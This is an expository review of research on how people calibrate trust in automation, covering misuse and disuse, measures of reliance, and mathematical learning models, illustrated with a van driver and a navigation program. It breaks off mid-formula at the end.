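# How people learn what to expect of automation: trust calibration, outcome feedback and perceived risk attitude

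## Trust, reliance and mental models of automation

Automation is technology that processes information, makes decisions or controls equipment with little or no human action. Few users can inspect how it works, so they go by their expectations of how often it is right, under what conditions it fails, and how much risk it takes for a better result. Researchers who study trust in automation examine where these expectations come from, how experience changes them, and whether people come to rely on a machine about as much as its performance warrants.

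A van driver has a delivery on the far side of a mountain range. The road over the pass takes 40 minutes when it is open. If snow has closed it, the driver must turn back and go round, and the whole trip takes 100 minutes. The valley road takes 60 minutes in any weather. A navigation program recommends the pass, but the driver looks at the clouds and is unsure whether to follow the recommendation.

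The program's capability is how likely it is to judge the state of the pass correctly under given conditions. It may be high in June and low in a January storm, and it does not depend on what the driver thinks. When an experimenter sets or counts the share of correct judgements, that share is called the program's reliability. The driver's mental model is the set of beliefs the driver uses to predict what the program will do and how well. The driver may believe, for example, that the program works from the speeds of other vehicles and so has little data at dawn. A software update can halve the program's errors without changing the driver's mental model.

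A mental model can be useful without being technically accurate. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, use the phrase "theory of machine" for a practical grasp of a system's strengths, limits and usual failures, and they allow that it may be technically inaccurate. But a false belief about a critical detail can be fatal. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and, out of habit, chose the first entry on the list that came up. The habit amounted to a belief about how the computer ordered its list, and the belief was wrong this time because the first entry was a beacon at Bogotá, far behind them. The computer turned the aircraft towards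 that beacon, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the result is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The paper places trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of the chain, such as the driver taking the pass. Two drivers may both believe that the program is right four times in five, but one may feel comfortable with that while the other does not. A driver may also trust the program but ignore it for lack of time to type in the address, or distrust it but follow it because the valley road has flooded.

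Some definitions of trust are wider. The most widely used one in organisational research makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, counts using a machine as one measure of trust in it, and remarks that the field has no agreed definition. Lee and See object that the wider definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of workload, effort and self-confidence, which seems right. If taking the pass counted as trust, the driver whose valley road is flooded would trust the program by definition.

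Risk attitude is how willing an agent is to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, with the odds held fixed. Suppose the valley road takes 60 minutes, while the pass takes 40 if it is open and 100 if it is not. If the program puts the chance of an open pass at 75 per cent, the pass takes 55 minutes on average (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100). A version that minimises average time recommends the pass. A more cautious version with the same forecast recommends the valley road, because it gives more weight to avoiding a one-in-four chance of a 100-minute trip than to saving five minutes on average. Both versions are equally capable of forecasting snow. The driver can't tell from the recommendations alone whether a program that keeps choosing the pass is more willing to take risks or overestimates the chance that the pass is open.

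Outcome feedback is information that shows, after a decision, whether the program or the driver's final choice was right. A driver who takes the pass finds out whether it is open. One who takes the valley road may never find out, so whether drivers rely on the program partly determines what feedback they get. Feedback can also disappear when nothing else changes, as when a dispatcher assigns routes and hears nothing back. The dispatcher's opinion of the program may still change, because the dispatcher sees its recommendations and may read boldness or caution into them.

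### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See describe well-fitted trust by three properties, including calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

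A driver's expectations can be well calibrated but have poor resolution. Suppose the program judges the pass correctly on 95 per cent of fair days and 65 per cent of stormy days, and that the two are equally common. A driver who expects 80 per cent accuracy every day is right on average, but underestimates the program on fair days and overestimates it on stormy days, when it is more likely to make a mistake.

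The remaining property, specificity, concerns what trust attaches to. Functional specificity means that trust differs between components or modes, as when the driver believes the program's travel times but doubts its snow forecasts. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability across moments or situations. It overlaps with resolution, but a driver may know that the program is worse in storms and still be slow to trust it less when snow begins.

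Lee and See sort the evidence a driver needs into performance (what the automation does, including its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People also reason from one to another. A run of good forecasts suggests a sound method, and someone who knows the method can guess how well the program will forecast unfamiliar weather. Trust that rests on only one kind of evidence is fragile. A driver who knows only the record cannot explain a bad forecast, whereas one who knows that a weather station failed can limit their doubt to that station.

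### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on people's performance. Abuse can itself promote both misuse and disuse.

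Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. For example, a sensor on a mountain pass might catch 99 per cent of rockfalls and raise a false alarm on only 2 per cent of the days without one. If rocks fall on one day in 500, a driver will meet about ten false alarms for every real one. Ignoring the alarm would then seem sensible, even though the sensor is technically excellent.

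Dzindolet and colleagues defined misuse and disuse by comparison with a rational person, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when one's own judgement would serve better. Research on AI advice mostly judges reliance by whether the AI's output is correct. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), a study of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives the usual version of this standard, which is that people should follow the AI when it is correct and themselves when it is not. Overreliance then means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

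The two standards disagree about particular cases. A driver who follows an excellent forecast and meets a snowdrift has accepted a wrong output but has not misused the forecast, since relying on it was the better bet that morning. No one can apply the second standard when deciding, because people learn only afterwards whether the output was correct. That standard is sensible for scoring many decisions but poor for judging a single one. Calling the driver foolish only because of the snowdrift would be outcome bias, the habit of giving a result more weight than it deserves as evidence of a decision's quality.

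### When reliance pays

If both kinds of error are equally bad, people should accept an aid's advice when it is more likely to be right than they are. A driver who is right 80 per cent of the time therefore has no more reason to rely on a program when its accuracy improves from 60 to 70 per cent. People can only act on the chances they perceive, so Dzindolet and colleagues make reliance depend on the perceived reliability of the aid compared with that of doing the job by hand. A driver can therefore make the wrong choice by misjudging either the program's reliability or their own.

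Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the prior probability of a failure and the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms. Because errors are seldom equally harmful, it also requires the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones.

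The driver faces the same kind of problem. Suppose the program is right on 80 per cent of days and the driver on 70 per cent, whether the pass is open or shut. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and the pass is open on half of all days. This morning the program forecasts an open pass and the driver thinks it is shut. On any given day, the probability that the program is right and the driver wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Given this morning's disagreement, the chance that the pass is open is therefore 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 per cent. If wrongly expecting an open pass is as bad as wrongly expecting a shut one, the driver should go with the program.

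But trying a shut pass wastes 40 minutes compared with the valley road, while avoiding an open one wastes only 20. If *p* is the chance that the pass is open, taking it saves time on average when 20*p* > 40(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above two thirds. At 63 per cent the driver should take the valley road, even though the program is the better judge of the two. If the base rate were instead seven open days in ten, the same disagreement would leave an 80 per cent chance that the pass is open, and the driver should take it.

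This all depends on the assumption that the two make unrelated mistakes. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers agents whose probabilities are statistically calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. It shows that any method of combining their yes-or-no judgements that guarantees results no worse than the least accurate agent's must essentially always follow the same agent, except where another agent is completely certain. Deciding whom to believe when they disagree therefore requires knowing how their judgements are related, as well as how far to believe each one separately.

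Campagner and his co-authors analyse the disagreements between driver and program. If the driver keeps any answer on which both agree, the pair's accuracy can differ from the program's only on days when the driver overrides it. Each correct override adds a success and each mistaken one removes one, so when the program is more accurate than the driver, the two together beat either alone if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. It therefore helps the driver to know when the program fails, for example when the radio reports a jackknifed lorry and the program has not received the report. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A better overall mental model of the program, such as knowing that it is right 80 per cent of the time, does not help here.

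### From control rooms to AI advice

Research on trust in automation began with people who supervise automated plants. Sheridan argued in 1975 that trust might mediate people's relationships with automation as it does their relationships with each other. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automation leaves operators to check that the system is running correctly, and to call for help or take over when it is not. Both tasks require operators to judge when the machine can be trusted.

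Muir proposed a theory of that judgement in 1987 and extended it in 1994. Muir based it on research on trust between people, and proposed that people come to trust a machine when it is predictable and dependable, and when they have faith that it will behave as expected in situations nobody has yet seen. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, credit Muir with the ideal of calibrated trust, in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, then compared operators' trust in automatic controllers with their confidence in their own manual control, which is the comparison that the rule for relying is based on.

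Lee and See's 2004 synthesis became the standard reference, but it suited the machines of its time. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) point out that those machines, such as robotic arms on assembly lines, had no social abilities like negotiating or building rapport. Lucas and colleagues keep the core definition of calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement, but broaden the reasons a worker might trust a system that converses like a colleague.

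Meanwhile, researchers have shifted their emphasis from attitude to behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and finds that researchers still define appropriate reliance in several incompatible ways. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating trust, reliance and capability as separate quantities and comparing each with the other two. Such care is particularly warranted with AI advisers, since a person may come to trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, even though agreement is not evidence that either is right (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

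## How beliefs and reliance are measured

A researcher studying whether a van driver's trust in a navigation program matches its accuracy can count how often the program is right, but cannot observe trust directly. The researcher can ask the driver what they think of the program, how likely its next forecast is to be right, or what it will recommend. The researcher can also watch whether the driver follows or checks its advice. These measures often disagree, so a finding that people kept or lost a belief about a system depends partly on which measure the researcher used.

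### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published the most widely used questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a US Air Force report that became a journal article in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". Respondents rate each one from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

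To build the scale, Jian and colleagues chose 96 words related to trust, with help from seven students of linguistics or English. They had 120 people rate how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people compare 30 of the words pair by pair. They then used a statistical procedure to group similar words and wrote statements to represent the groups. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love". Because none of these tasks involved using a machine, the researchers proposed a further test, in which they would change a system's quality and see whether people's use of it and their ratings changed together.

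Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people videos of good and bad chatbots and self-driving cars, and found that separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score, though still imperfectly. The scale does detect large differences, with average trust at 4.57 for a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and 2.00 for one that made errors such as calling 50 bigger than 5,000.

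A trust score of 4.57 on the questionnaire can't be compared directly with a reliability of 80 per cent, because the two are on different scales. The questionnaire can show that trust has risen, or that one group trusts a system more than another does, but not that trust is too high. A slider from 0 to 100 has the same problem, since a person who gives "I can trust the system" an 80 isn't saying that the system is right 80 per cent of the time. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most earlier studies also measured trust only once, at the end of the experiment, which can't show whether it fell and recovered along the way.

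### Estimates and predictions

A driver's estimate of the chance that a program will be right can be compared directly with the program's reliability, because both are in the same units. If the driver thinks the program is right 90 per cent of the time and the true figure is 80, the driver overestimates its reliability by ten percentage points. Asking about each forecast separately also shows whether the driver knows which forecasts to doubt.

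Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this method with three language models that are now several generations old. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored the estimates in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the mismatch across bins:

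ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average estimate in bin *b* − share correct in bin *b*|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the AUC of their estimates was only about 0.59 to 0.60 across the three models. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Lowering every participant estimate by the same amount would have reduced the overestimation without changing the AUC.

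Better estimates do not guarantee better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved on both scores, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not tell them which answer was correct.

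Asking people to predict what a system will do tests their mental model more directly. The driver may have noticed that the program always recommends the pass before eight o'clock, and so be able to predict its advice perfectly without knowing whether the advice is good. Accuracy can also overstate how well a person understands the system. If the program recommends the pass on nine days in ten, a person who always predicts the pass will be right 90 per cent of the time without knowing anything else about it.

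Predictions can also reveal what risk attitude the driver attributes to the program. The researcher tells the driver the program's estimate of the chance that the pass is open, and asks which road it will recommend. With the travel times given earlier, a program that minimises average time switches to the pass once that chance exceeds two thirds. A driver who expects the program to choose the valley road until the chance reaches 90 per cent thinks it is more cautious than one that minimises average time. The researcher has to state the forecast because a prediction of "valley road" could otherwise mean that the driver expects either caution or a forecast of snow.

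### Acceptance and checking

Most experiments on AI advice now record a person's answer before they see the advice and again afterwards, when they may change it. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot tell a person who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it.

Researchers can also measure how much of the evidence a person inspects before accepting advice. If a program advises a driver to take a mountain pass, a driver who checks a webcam there before setting off is relying on the program less than one who doesn't check. But the driver may check out of curiosity or because the company requires it, and Bridgwater and colleagues found that questioning a robot is a poor measure of trust in it.

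Some researchers infer beliefs from behaviour. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, define trust as the user's estimate of the system's chance of success. They regard questionnaires as too intrusive during a task, so they infer trust from choices. Their 70 participants either inspected road images for potholes themselves or left the inspection to a drone. When a participant chose the drone, Okamura and Yamada inferred that the participant rated its chance of success above their own.

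That inference shows only whether participants think the drone is more or less accurate than they are. In a simulated storm the drone was right half the time, while people in a preliminary test were right 79 per cent of the time. A participant who knew their own accuracy but thought the drone was right 75 per cent of the time would still inspect by hand, so their choice would not reveal the 25-point overestimate.

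Effort also makes it harder to infer beliefs from reliance. In one group that received no warnings, participants left about 72 per cent of inspections to the drone during the storm, even though an on-screen indicator showed its reliability. They may have ignored the indicator, or read it but not cared enough about potholes to do the inspections themselves.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose that each morning the driver sees the program's forecast and then tells a dispatcher whether the pass is open. A road crew later records whether it was. Over 100 mornings the program is right 80 times, and the driver believes it is right 80 per cent of the time.

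| | Driver followed the forecast | Driver rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Forecast wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The driver made 16 mistakes of each kind, but the rates differ. The driver relied on 16 of the 20 wrong forecasts, so the overreliance rate is 80 per cent. The driver did not rely on 16 of the 80 right forecasts, so the underreliance rate is 20 per cent. Believed and true reliability are both 80 per cent, so the gap between them is zero.

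The driver's average belief is exactly right, and the driver follows the program on 80 per cent of mornings, but follows the same share of wrong forecasts as right ones. The driver's final report is therefore correct on 64 + 4 = 68 mornings, compared with 80 if the driver had always followed the program. A second driver with the same belief might also follow 80 forecasts, but choose 76 right ones and four wrong ones. That driver would be correct on 92 mornings, with overreliance of 20 per cent and underreliance of 5 per cent.

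Always following the program counts as 100 per cent overreliance, yet the first driver would have done better by doing so. A high rate of overreliance is therefore evidence of poor judgement only if the person could have recognised the wrong forecasts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another approach, checking whether the person and system together do better than the person alone.

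That comparison needs the driver's first answers. Suppose these were right on 70 mornings, and the driver kept every answer that the program agreed with. The two disagreed on 38 mornings. The program was right on 24 of these, and the driver switched to its answer on eight of those 24. The driver was right on the other 14 but switched on ten of them. Switching therefore corrected eight answers and spoiled ten, so the driver's total fell from 70 correct answers to 68.

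*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several measures that use first answers in this way:

| Measure | What it counts | Result for the first driver |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the program's | 80/100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the program's answer, out of all disagreements | 18/38 = 47% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the program when it was right and the driver was wrong | 8/24 = 33% |
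| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch when the driver was right and the program was wrong | 4/14 = 29% |

The agreement fraction is high only because the driver's initial judgment matched the forecast on 62 mornings. Similarly, on six of the 16 mornings counted as overreliance, the driver had made the same mistake before seeing the forecast.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran an experiment much like the test that Jian and colleagues proposed. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and answered again. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in ten-point steps for one group and fell from 100 to 50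 for the other. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system". Holland and colleagues measured dependence by the switch fraction.

Among the 80 participants analysed, dependence tended to rise with the aid's reliability in one group and fall with it in the other. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself. Trust ratings did not change reliably in either group. In a similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups even though performance followed the aid's reliability.

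Participants may have noticed the change in reliability without reporting it, or they may have switched answers more often with the better aid without changing their opinion of it. Suppose a person's first answers are right 70 per cent of the time. When the aid disagrees, the person is right in 70 per cent of cases if the aid is 50 per cent reliable, but in only about 21 per cent if it is 90 per cent reliable. People who feel less sure when they are wrong would therefore switch more often with the better aid. This requires some sense of which first answers are likely to be wrong, and Holland and colleagues doubt that their participants had it.

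The researchers suspect that participants lacked the feedback needed to judge their own performance, and that even delayed feedback could help people judge it better. Using only ratings or only switches could give a misleading answer about whether beliefs survive when outcomes are withheld. In this experiment, the ratings alone would have shown no sign that people responded to the change, while the switches alone might have suggested that they had learned about the aid. Asking participants to estimate the aid's reliability after each block would have helped to distinguish responding to the change from learning about the aid.

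Trust ratings can also change without a change in behaviour. A survey of the field, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), lists experiments in which self-reported trust increased but behaviour was not affected.

### The limits of self-report

Some researchers ask people directly whether their trust is well calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea about one AI system of their choice. Rehman asked how closely their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more tended to rate their trust as better calibrated (a correlation of 0.63), and people who gave higher calibration ratings also tended to report relying on the system more (0.60).

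These answers cannot show whether anyone's trust matched a system's real performance, because the survey did not record which kind of system each person had chosen or how often it was right. Rehman points out that people who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. For example, a driver who has never noticed the system's mistakes could sincerely give the highest ratings to both the system and their own judgement of it.

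Observing behaviour avoids this problem, but laboratory tasks seldom give people much to lose. Holland and colleagues paid participants four Canadian dollars for 300 trials, plus two more for accuracy above 70 per cent. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most participants were lay people or crowd workers, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated AI. If trust requires vulnerability, as in Lee and See's definition, some of these tasks may barely involve trust. A participant may accept advice just to finish sooner. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to overrely when a correct answer is worth more to them, for example when it keeps them from sending an unprofessional email to their boss. Rates of overreliance in low-stakes tasks may therefore poorly predict how often people accept bad advice at work.

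### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking participants to rate a belief after every trial lets researchers track how it changes, but the asking may also affect the belief. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) relate this concern to the "question-behaviour effect", in which answering a questionnaire influences what people do next.

Asking people to report their trust during a task may have only a small effect on their reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), overreliance was 34.8 per cent among people who reported their trust and 37.2 per cent among those who did not, while underreliance was 40.7 and 42.0 per cent respectively. But a small average difference can hide larger effects that offset each other. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, rating one's own confidence had no overall effect on performance, yet it tended to help confident people and harm unconfident ones. The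 results suggested that repeated exposure to the word "confident" was responsible.

Neither comparison measured how quickly people learn about a system, so it is unknown whether giving ratings after every trial changes that learning. A person who expects to rate the system again may watch it more closely and learn faster, or may repeat the previous number to seem consistent. In an experiment that withholds outcomes, researchers could not distinguish this repetition from an unchanged belief. They can check for these effects by randomly assigning some participants to give ratings throughout and others to give one only at the end, then comparing the two groups' final estimates and reliance.

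## Mathematical models of learning from successes and failures

A learning model is a rule that turns a series of results into a series of beliefs. Suppose the van driver finds out every evening whether the navigation program was right about the pass, and then estimates the chance that its next forecast will be right. A model predicts each estimate from the results the driver has seen so far. Researchers fit several models to the same person's estimates and see which predicts them most closely.

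Let *xₜ* be 1 if forecast *t* was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let *rₜ* be the driver's estimate of the program's reliability after seeing that result. The models differ mainly in how much old results count towards *rₜ*.

### Weighing all results equally

The beta-binomial model suits a driver who believes that the program has one fixed reliability, much as a bent coin has one fixed chance of landing heads. Two numbers, *p* and *q*, represent the driver's starting belief, and they work like *p* successes and *q* failures seen in advance. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, the estimate is

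*r* = (*p* + *s*) / (*p* + *q* + *s* + *f*)

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the driver finds each reliability between 0 and 1. Setting *p* and *q* to 1 gives a uniform prior, in which every reliability is equally plausible, and a first estimate of 0.5. After nine correct forecasts the estimate is 10/11, or 0.91, and if the tenth is wrong it falls to 10/12, or 0.83.

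The order of the results doesn't affect the estimate. If the wrong forecast had come first, the estimate after ten forecasts would still be 0.83. A single result also matters less as the record grows, so a failure after 99 successes lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Weighting every past outcome equally works well for a program whose reliability never changes, but it is slow to detect a change. Suppose the driver has seen 90 right forecasts out of 100 when a weather station breaks, and from then on the program is right half the time. After 20 more forecasts, ten of them right, the driver's estimate of the program's reliability is still 0.83.

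### Learning from prediction errors

Under the delta rule, the driver revises the estimate by a fixed share of the latest prediction error:

*rₜ* = *rₜ₋₁* + *α*(*xₜ* − *rₜ₋₁*)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the result minus the driver's previous estimate. The learning rate *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the driver never learns, and at 1 the new estimate equals the latest result. On a day with no result there is no prediction error, so the estimate does not change.

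Suppose a driver's estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first success produces a prediction error of 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.1 to 0.6. After nine successes it reaches 0.93. If the automation then fails, the prediction error is −0.93, and the estimate falls by a fifth of that amount to 0.75.

| Results so far | Beta-binomial, uniform prior | Delta rule, *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
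| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Nine successes | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Nine successes, one failure | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| The same, then five more successes | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The delta-rule estimate falls further after the failure but also recovers further. The reason is clearer if one writes the rule as a weighted average of everything the driver has seen:

*rₜ* = (1 − *α*)ᵗ *r₀* + Σ *α*(1 − *α*)ⁱ *xₜ₋ᵢ*

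Here *r₀* is the starting estimate, and *i* counts back from the latest result (*i* = 0) to the first (*i* = *t* − 1). With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest result has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent and the one before that about 13 per cent. This extra influence of recent results is the recency effect. If the failure had come before the nine successes, the final estimate would be 0.92 instead of 0.75.

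Like the other model, the beta-binomial model changes its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, but that fraction is 1/(*p* + *q* + *t*), which shrinks with every result. With a uniform prior, the fraction is 1/3 for the first forecast and 1/12 for the tenth.

A constant learning rate forces a compromise between a stable estimate and quick adaptation to change. If the program stays 80 per cent reliable, the estimate of a driver with a learning rate of 0.2 keeps varying around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A learning rate of 0.03 cuts that to about five points, but 40 forecasts after a real change in reliability, the driver's old estimate still has a weight of 30 per cent in the current one.

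### Adjusting to a change in reliability

A learner can avoid the compromise by learning slowly while nothing changes and quickly when something does. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (2013) illustrates the problem with a made-up share price that averages $10 until a change moves the average to $20. A single delta rule predicts the price accurately before the change but poorly just after it. The paper approximates the ideal solution by combining several delta rules, and reports that a combination of only a few best describes human behaviour. *Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) fixed an error that had affected some of the paper's results.

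People seem to vary their learning rates in this way. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024), 96 people estimated probabilities that changed abruptly and often. They adapted their learning rates after a change, and their estimates correlated at 0.80 with those of an ideal learner who saw the same results.

The two-kernel delta rule is a simple version of the idea. The driver keeps two running estimates, each with its own delta rule. Both start from the same value, but the slow estimate has a low learning rate and the fast one has a high learning rate. The driver normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold *T*, because a large gap suggests that the program has changed.

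For example, the driver might have a starting estimate of 0.74, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.30, which are typical of the values that fit people's judgements. After nine successes the slow estimate is 0.80 and the fast one 0.99, so the driver reports 0.80. One failure lowers them to 0.78 and 0.65, and the report falls only to 0.78. A second failure lowers them to 0.75 and 0.42. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the report drops to 0.42. If the next forecast is right, the gap falls below the threshold again and the report rises to 0.76.

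In 2014, Gallistel and co-authors proposed a different model, called "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The driver keeps the current estimate of the program's reliability until recent results are badly out of line with it, rather than revising it after each result. If they are, the driver considers whether the reliability changed at some earlier point. If the evidence for a change is strong enough, the driver marks a change point and from then on counts only the results after it. The driver can also reconsider the latest change point and delete it.

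Suppose the program is right on 36 of 40 forecasts and then on five of the next ten. A driver with a uniform prior who counts all 50 results estimates its reliability at 0.81. If the driver decides that the program's reliability changed after forecast 40 and counts only the last ten results, the estimate drops at once to 0.50. A graph of such a driver's estimates has long flat stretches and sudden steps.

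### Recalling particular cases

When asked about the program, the driver might think back to particular days instead of keeping a running estimate. In one memory-sampling model, the driver recalls either a single past result or the starting belief, and answers accordingly. The chance of recalling each result equals its weight under the delta rule. After nine successes followed by a failure, with the same rate of 0.2, the driver has a 20 per cent chance of recalling the failure and answering 0, a 69 per cent chance of recalling a success and answering 1, and an 11 per cent chance of falling back on the starting belief of 0.5. The average of many such answers is 0.75, the same as under the delta rule, although each individual answer is 0, 0.5 or 1.

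In a second version, the driver recalls either the latest result or the average of all results. In a third, called contingent sampling, the driver looks for earlier moments that resemble the present one. For example, if the last two forecasts were right, the driver recalls what happened the other times two forecasts in a row were right. If this happened twice before, and the next forecast was right once and wrong once, the estimate is 50 per cent.

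Memory can also explain how people learn when to doubt an aid. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, by Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, models a task in which 16 participants searched aerial images for a target. On each trial they chose between an automated aid that immediately pointed to a location but was right only 70 per cent of the time, and a second aid that was always right but took five seconds. On-screen information about the age of the data, the number of sensors or both helped participants predict when the automated aid would fail.

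Each memory in the model holds a situation, a choice and its outcome. How easily it comes to mind depends on its activation:

*Aᵢ* = log Σ *tⱼ*⁻ᵈ

*tⱼ* is the time since the *j*th occurrence of memory *i*, and *d* is a decay rate, set at 0.5, so an occurrence four times as old adds half as much to the sum. The model gives extra weight to memories of situations like the current one, blends the remembered outcomes into an expected search time for each aid, and picks the aid with the shorter time. On a stormy morning, the van driver would recall other stormy mornings more readily, and so would expect less of the program than on a fair day.

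People and the model both overestimated the automated aid's reliability on average. Blaha and colleagues set the model's main parameters to the standard values from an existing theory of memory, which makes the resemblance more impressive than if they had tuned the parameters. However, with only one kind of on-screen information, the model was more likely than people to pass up the aid when the aid was right.

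### Comparing the models with people's judgements

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models on data from three earlier experiments. Two of these come from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022). Participants used a set of rules to sort vessels on a map into six types, such as cargo vessel. After classifying each vessel and rating their confidence, they saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct.

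The participants were 260 students at the University of Western Australia. The analysis excluded 20 who seemed not to engage with the reliability question, for example because they left the slider at its starting point of 50 more than half the time. The other 240 each worked in one of eight conditions. They received no warning before the automation's reliability changed.

| Condition | Reliability of the automation | Slow rate | Fast rate | Threshold |
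|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% for 40 decisions, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Low | 60% for 40, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 each | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 each | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Constant | 75% for 160 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Large drop | 90% for 40, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
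| Medium drop | 90% for 40, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Small drop | 90% for 40, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The last three columns give the average values that best fitted the two-kernel rule to participants' judgements. A model with more adjustable numbers can always fit more closely, so Strickland and colleagues scored each model by the Bayesian information criterion:

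BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

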